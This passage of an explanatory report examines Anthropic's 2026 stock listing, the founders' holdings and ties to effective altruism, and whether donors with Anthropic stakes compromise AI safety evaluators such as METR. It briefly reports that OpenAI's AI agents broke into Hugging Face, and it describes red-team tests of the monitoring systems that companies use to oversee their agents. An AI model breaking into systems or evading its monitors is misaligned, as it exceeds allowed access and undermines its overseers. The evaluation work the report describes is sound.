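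Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, holds about 900 times as much equity as he does. The couple's combined holding is now at the lower end of the tens of billions that Sol3:2 had thought might sway him. If she keeps her non-binding pledge to give away 80 per cent, about $4 billion will be left.

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17 and have moved sharply since. Daniela Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax and kept 238.0 million, according to FutureSearch (2026), which cites the final prospectus. The co-founders cannot sell any more shares for 365 days. During that time, nearly all of her fortune will depend on the share price of Anthropic, where her husband helps write the safety rules.

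The listing has weakened Karnofsky's 2024 argument that his wife's shares carried important voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a limited liability company to which the seven co-founders belong and which owns one special share. This share has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, but no claim on profits. Daniela Amodei can therefore influence those votes through the founders' company, however many ordinary shares she owns, unless its rules require members to keep a minimum number.

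Her brother has separated money from votes in another way. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million shares that once belonged to Dario Amodei are now in charitable donor-advised funds. He still votes them under proxy agreements. Neither arrangement would let the founders choose most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a majority of the directors.

Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, so her husband's job concerns the directors too. As a listed company, Anthropic must disclose transactions worth more than $120,000 with close relatives of its directors and executives, including the relatives' pay. Nasdaq, where its shares trade, also requires an independent body of the board to review such transactions. These rules cover Karnofsky's pay but not his advice on when a model is safe enough to release, which is the more serious conflict.

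### The dispute over effective altruism

The S-1 required Anthropic to state exactly who owned what. Its leaders were vaguer in 2025, when Wired asked them about effective altruism, a movement Karnofsky had helped to build. Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

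A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called this dishonest and listed the connections. Dario Amodei had written for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, a group whose members promise to give away a tenth of their income. Askell was the 67th. Three of the movement's largest funders had been early investors in Anthropic: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The writer did not want Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist company, but thought its leaders could simply say that the movement's principles motivated many people there.

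One commenter defended the remarks by pointing to the rest of the Wired article. It mentioned the early investors' links to the movement, and after Daniela Amodei's answer it noted that her husband had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and now worked at Anthropic. The commenter argued that, in this context, the quotations only made clear that Anthropic was not an effective altruist company. An Anthropic employee, speaking personally, partly agreed with the critics. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did, and thought the quotations were misleading on their own. But the employee also found many of the comments uncharitable, since journalists look for the most damaging things a person has said.

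Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep its distance from effective altruism. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had damaged the movement's reputation, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman report that the stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Daniela Amodei may well have meant what she said about the label, since people do drift away from movements and a large technology company is different from a charity. Her claim not to be an expert is harder to accept, given her husband's career. Anyone who relied on her answer alone would have badly underestimated how closely Anthropic's founders, early investors and trustees were connected.

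The connections came up again when Anthropic went public. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism. By then, some prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. One of them, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had sought to make companies compete on safety. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, by contrast, thought that effective altruism had too much influence at Anthropic, and that the listing had made fortunes for effective altruists there, including some who were "hiding in plain sight".

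## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether AI safety groups depend on Anthropic's success

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier AI models can do and assesses their risks, as a suitable evaluator. On 14 September Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, answered on X with what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. By the next day the post had nearly 5 million views, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026).

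### Bass's argument

Bass made the fullest public case that safety groups depend on Anthropic. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Good Ventures holds most of its wealth in Anthropic stock.
2. Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of groups that evaluate AI models, report on AI or press for regulation.
3. These groups get richer when Anthropic succeeds, and many would collapse if it failed.
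4. They therefore cannot judge Anthropic, or the dangers of AI, independently.

Bass also described a feedback loop in which, as the shares rise, more money reaches journalists who write about the dangers of AI and evaluators who offer to measure them. Public alarm then makes Anthropic's models look powerful, he said, and brings regulation closer. He called the result a "regulatory capture machine", meaning that Anthropic would end up with rules that favored it.

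This can happen without anyone giving an order or taking a bribe, so the argument could hold even if everyone involved is honest. But its conclusion depends on all four steps, and some have much better support than others.

### How much of Good Ventures is Anthropic stock

Moskovitz has largely confirmed that the foundation owns the shares. In a Bluesky post that Wise quotes, he wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". He presumably meant Good Ventures, although in November his spokesman was still declining to name the recipient. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has written that the shares did not go to Coefficient itself.

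The foundation's latest tax return does not settle the matter. Wise found that it reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks by name, but groups private investments under general headings. Anthropic, which was still a private company then, is not named.

Bass's claim that Anthropic makes up the majority of the portfolio was probably wrong when he wrote it. He valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion, which was the value in May 2026 of a 0.8 per cent stake, the upper limit Forbes had given. If the tax return listed the shares at about $500 million, the foundation's other assets came to $9.6 billion, and a $7.7 billion stake would be 45 per cent of the new total. A stake of $2.6 billion, the low estimate for the same month, would be 21 per cent, which is still a lot for a foundation to have in one company. The stock market listing may since have pushed the highest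 estimate just past half.

### Who funds the groups

The funding link is clearest for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass accused of placing alarming articles in major publications. Wise reports that Coefficient Giving's grants archive lists two grants to Tarbell worth $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting.

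Coefficient also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood was one of two groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR is central to Bass's case, but its link to Good Ventures is the weakest of the three. On its website, METR names about twenty supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them, but the list ends with "many others", so it does not rule out funding from either.

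The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up but admits to having no proof, and METR's public list does not mention RAND. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the RAND money was part of that, it made up about a seventh. Open Philanthropy had also earlier funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR separated in 2023.

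Bass may have focused on the wrong investor, since METR's list of funding sources connects it to early Anthropic investors other than Moskovitz. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's Series A. METR does not publish how much it received from either source, and it is unclear how much Anthropic stock the two men still own.

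Bass's claim that Good Ventures is the "overwhelming" funder of the whole network is harder to test, because he gave no percentage in the post. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), but that total includes global health and animal welfare, so it doesn't show what share of AI safety funding comes from Coefficient.

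### Payment by the company

Taken literally, the claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it does use large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which these companies charge for the use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are as good as cash. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, but without the free ones it would have to buy them or do less research.

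METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave the free access as an example. At the time, METR would also accept donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?*, METR now cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

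Other evaluators and researchers do take company money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government money should pay for such work, but said neither was available yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discloses in *Support us* that it receives money from large AI companies such as Google.

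METR's rules are strict compared with these arrangements. Its remaining financial conflict is that some of its donors may own Anthropic shares. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but an evaluator that owns no shares can still rely on a donor who owns many.

None of the parties seems to have publicly replied to Bass in detail. Moskovitz and Berger commented on the shares before his post appeared. METR's funding rules counter the payroll claim but not the argument about donors, to which Anthropic and Coefficient Giving do not appear to have responded.

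### What the groups stand to gain or lose

Bass wrote that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too. Good Ventures' older tax returns suggest this is unlikely. The foundation paid out $377 million for charitable purposes in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica, before Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake in early 2025. Since it could give on this scale without the shares, it would probably survive losing them.

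The possible gain is larger. American private foundations must generally distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so an extra $7 billion in shares would require Good Ventures to give away about $350 million more annually. That would nearly double its 2024 payout. Malaria prevention and farm animal welfare would compete for the money, but AI safety groups could reasonably expect a good part of it. They would be more vulnerable if they had already hired staff because they expected larger grants.

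### How METR has judged Anthropic

METR criticised Anthropic in a review published in May 2026, which is evidence against the claim that its funding made it lenient. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that there was little danger of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR replied in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found significant problems with the argument's rigour and thought that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk.

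METR staff have tested both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows a limited comparison. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Neither test suggests special treatment for Anthropic. But two tests are far too few to detect a slight bias, and a bias might show up in the questions that METR chose not to ask.

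Gyges objects mainly to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, is now on METR's technical staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

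METR's conflict-of-interest policy says staff must ask whether fully publishing a conflict would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applied this test to METR and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter calling for independent evaluators. He asked readers to imagine oil company investors funding the charities that set up the inspectors of oil companies. He expected the reply that the investors had given their shares to charity, but thought this missed the point because the public has to trust the whole structure.

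Bak-Coleman is right that METR could do honest work and still fail its own test. The analogy is less convincing about motives, because oil investors who set up a friendly inspectorate would be protecting their own money, whereas Moskovitz says he has given his shares away.

Anthropic also has more direct leverage over METR than any donor does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. Gyges adds that Anthropic could ask them to leave. METR would need this access regardless of how it was funded.

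### Too much regulation or too little

Critics of the funding disagree about its effect. One camp thinks it pays for exaggerated fears and for rules that help Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Dario Amodei answered that month that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That answers the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups reasonably well, though the law could still suit Anthropic better than some of its larger rivals. Bass extended Sacks's charge against the company to the donors.

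Some safety advocates worry about the opposite, that Coefficient Giving is too gentle with Anthropic and mainly backs policies the company accepts. One commenter suggested this when Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board. Advocates have also grown more critical of Anthropic's own proposals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a draft AI bill leaked from the company was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

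Sacks's charge would gain support if Coefficient's grantees favoured rules that burdened Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, or changed their positions as Anthropic's shares rose. The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because Open Philanthropy was already funding work on the dangers of AI in 2017, years before there was any Anthropic stock to protect, and Moskovitz called for a slowdown on the day of the listing.

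The claim that Coefficient is too gentle with Anthropic would be stronger with data on how often it turns down groups that campaign against the company or for a pause in AI development. Its public archive lists only the grants it made, so outsiders cannot see the refusals. The grantees' response to the leaked bill would be easier to check. It would be hard to describe grantees that publicly opposed the bill as lobbyists for Anthropic or as friends too timid to oppose it.

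The two suspicions are partly compatible, since a rule could be strict enough to burden a smaller company but mild enough for Anthropic to tolerate. Bass's theory similarly requires the network to exaggerate the danger of AI in general while playing down the danger of Anthropic's models. METR's May review fits poorly with the claim about Anthropic's models.

### The money still to come

AI safety groups' dependence on Anthropic's success could soon become much greater, whatever its extent in 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, AsiaOne reports. That is eleven times the assets listed in Good Ventures' latest tax return. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of equity with further shares.

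Little of this money will arrive immediately, because many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will also go to other causes, such as global health. According to Stan, Berger expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger made that forecast before Anthropic went public, and it assumed that OpenAI would go public too.

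Coefficient Giving has been trying to rely less on Moskovitz and Tuna by advising other donors. If the new donors are Anthropic's founders and employees, Coefficient Giving could depend even more on one company's share price. Safety groups hoping for gifts from these donors in 2027 also have a reason to avoid offending them now.

METR's ban on donations from AI company employees offers some protection. But as worded, it may not stop an employee from giving to a pooled fund that independently chooses to fund METR, and METR already accepts money from pooled funds. The link to Anthropic's share price would weaken if donors or their charities sold the stock and invested in something else, but the co-founders, who have promised the most, cannot sell their own shares until November 2027.
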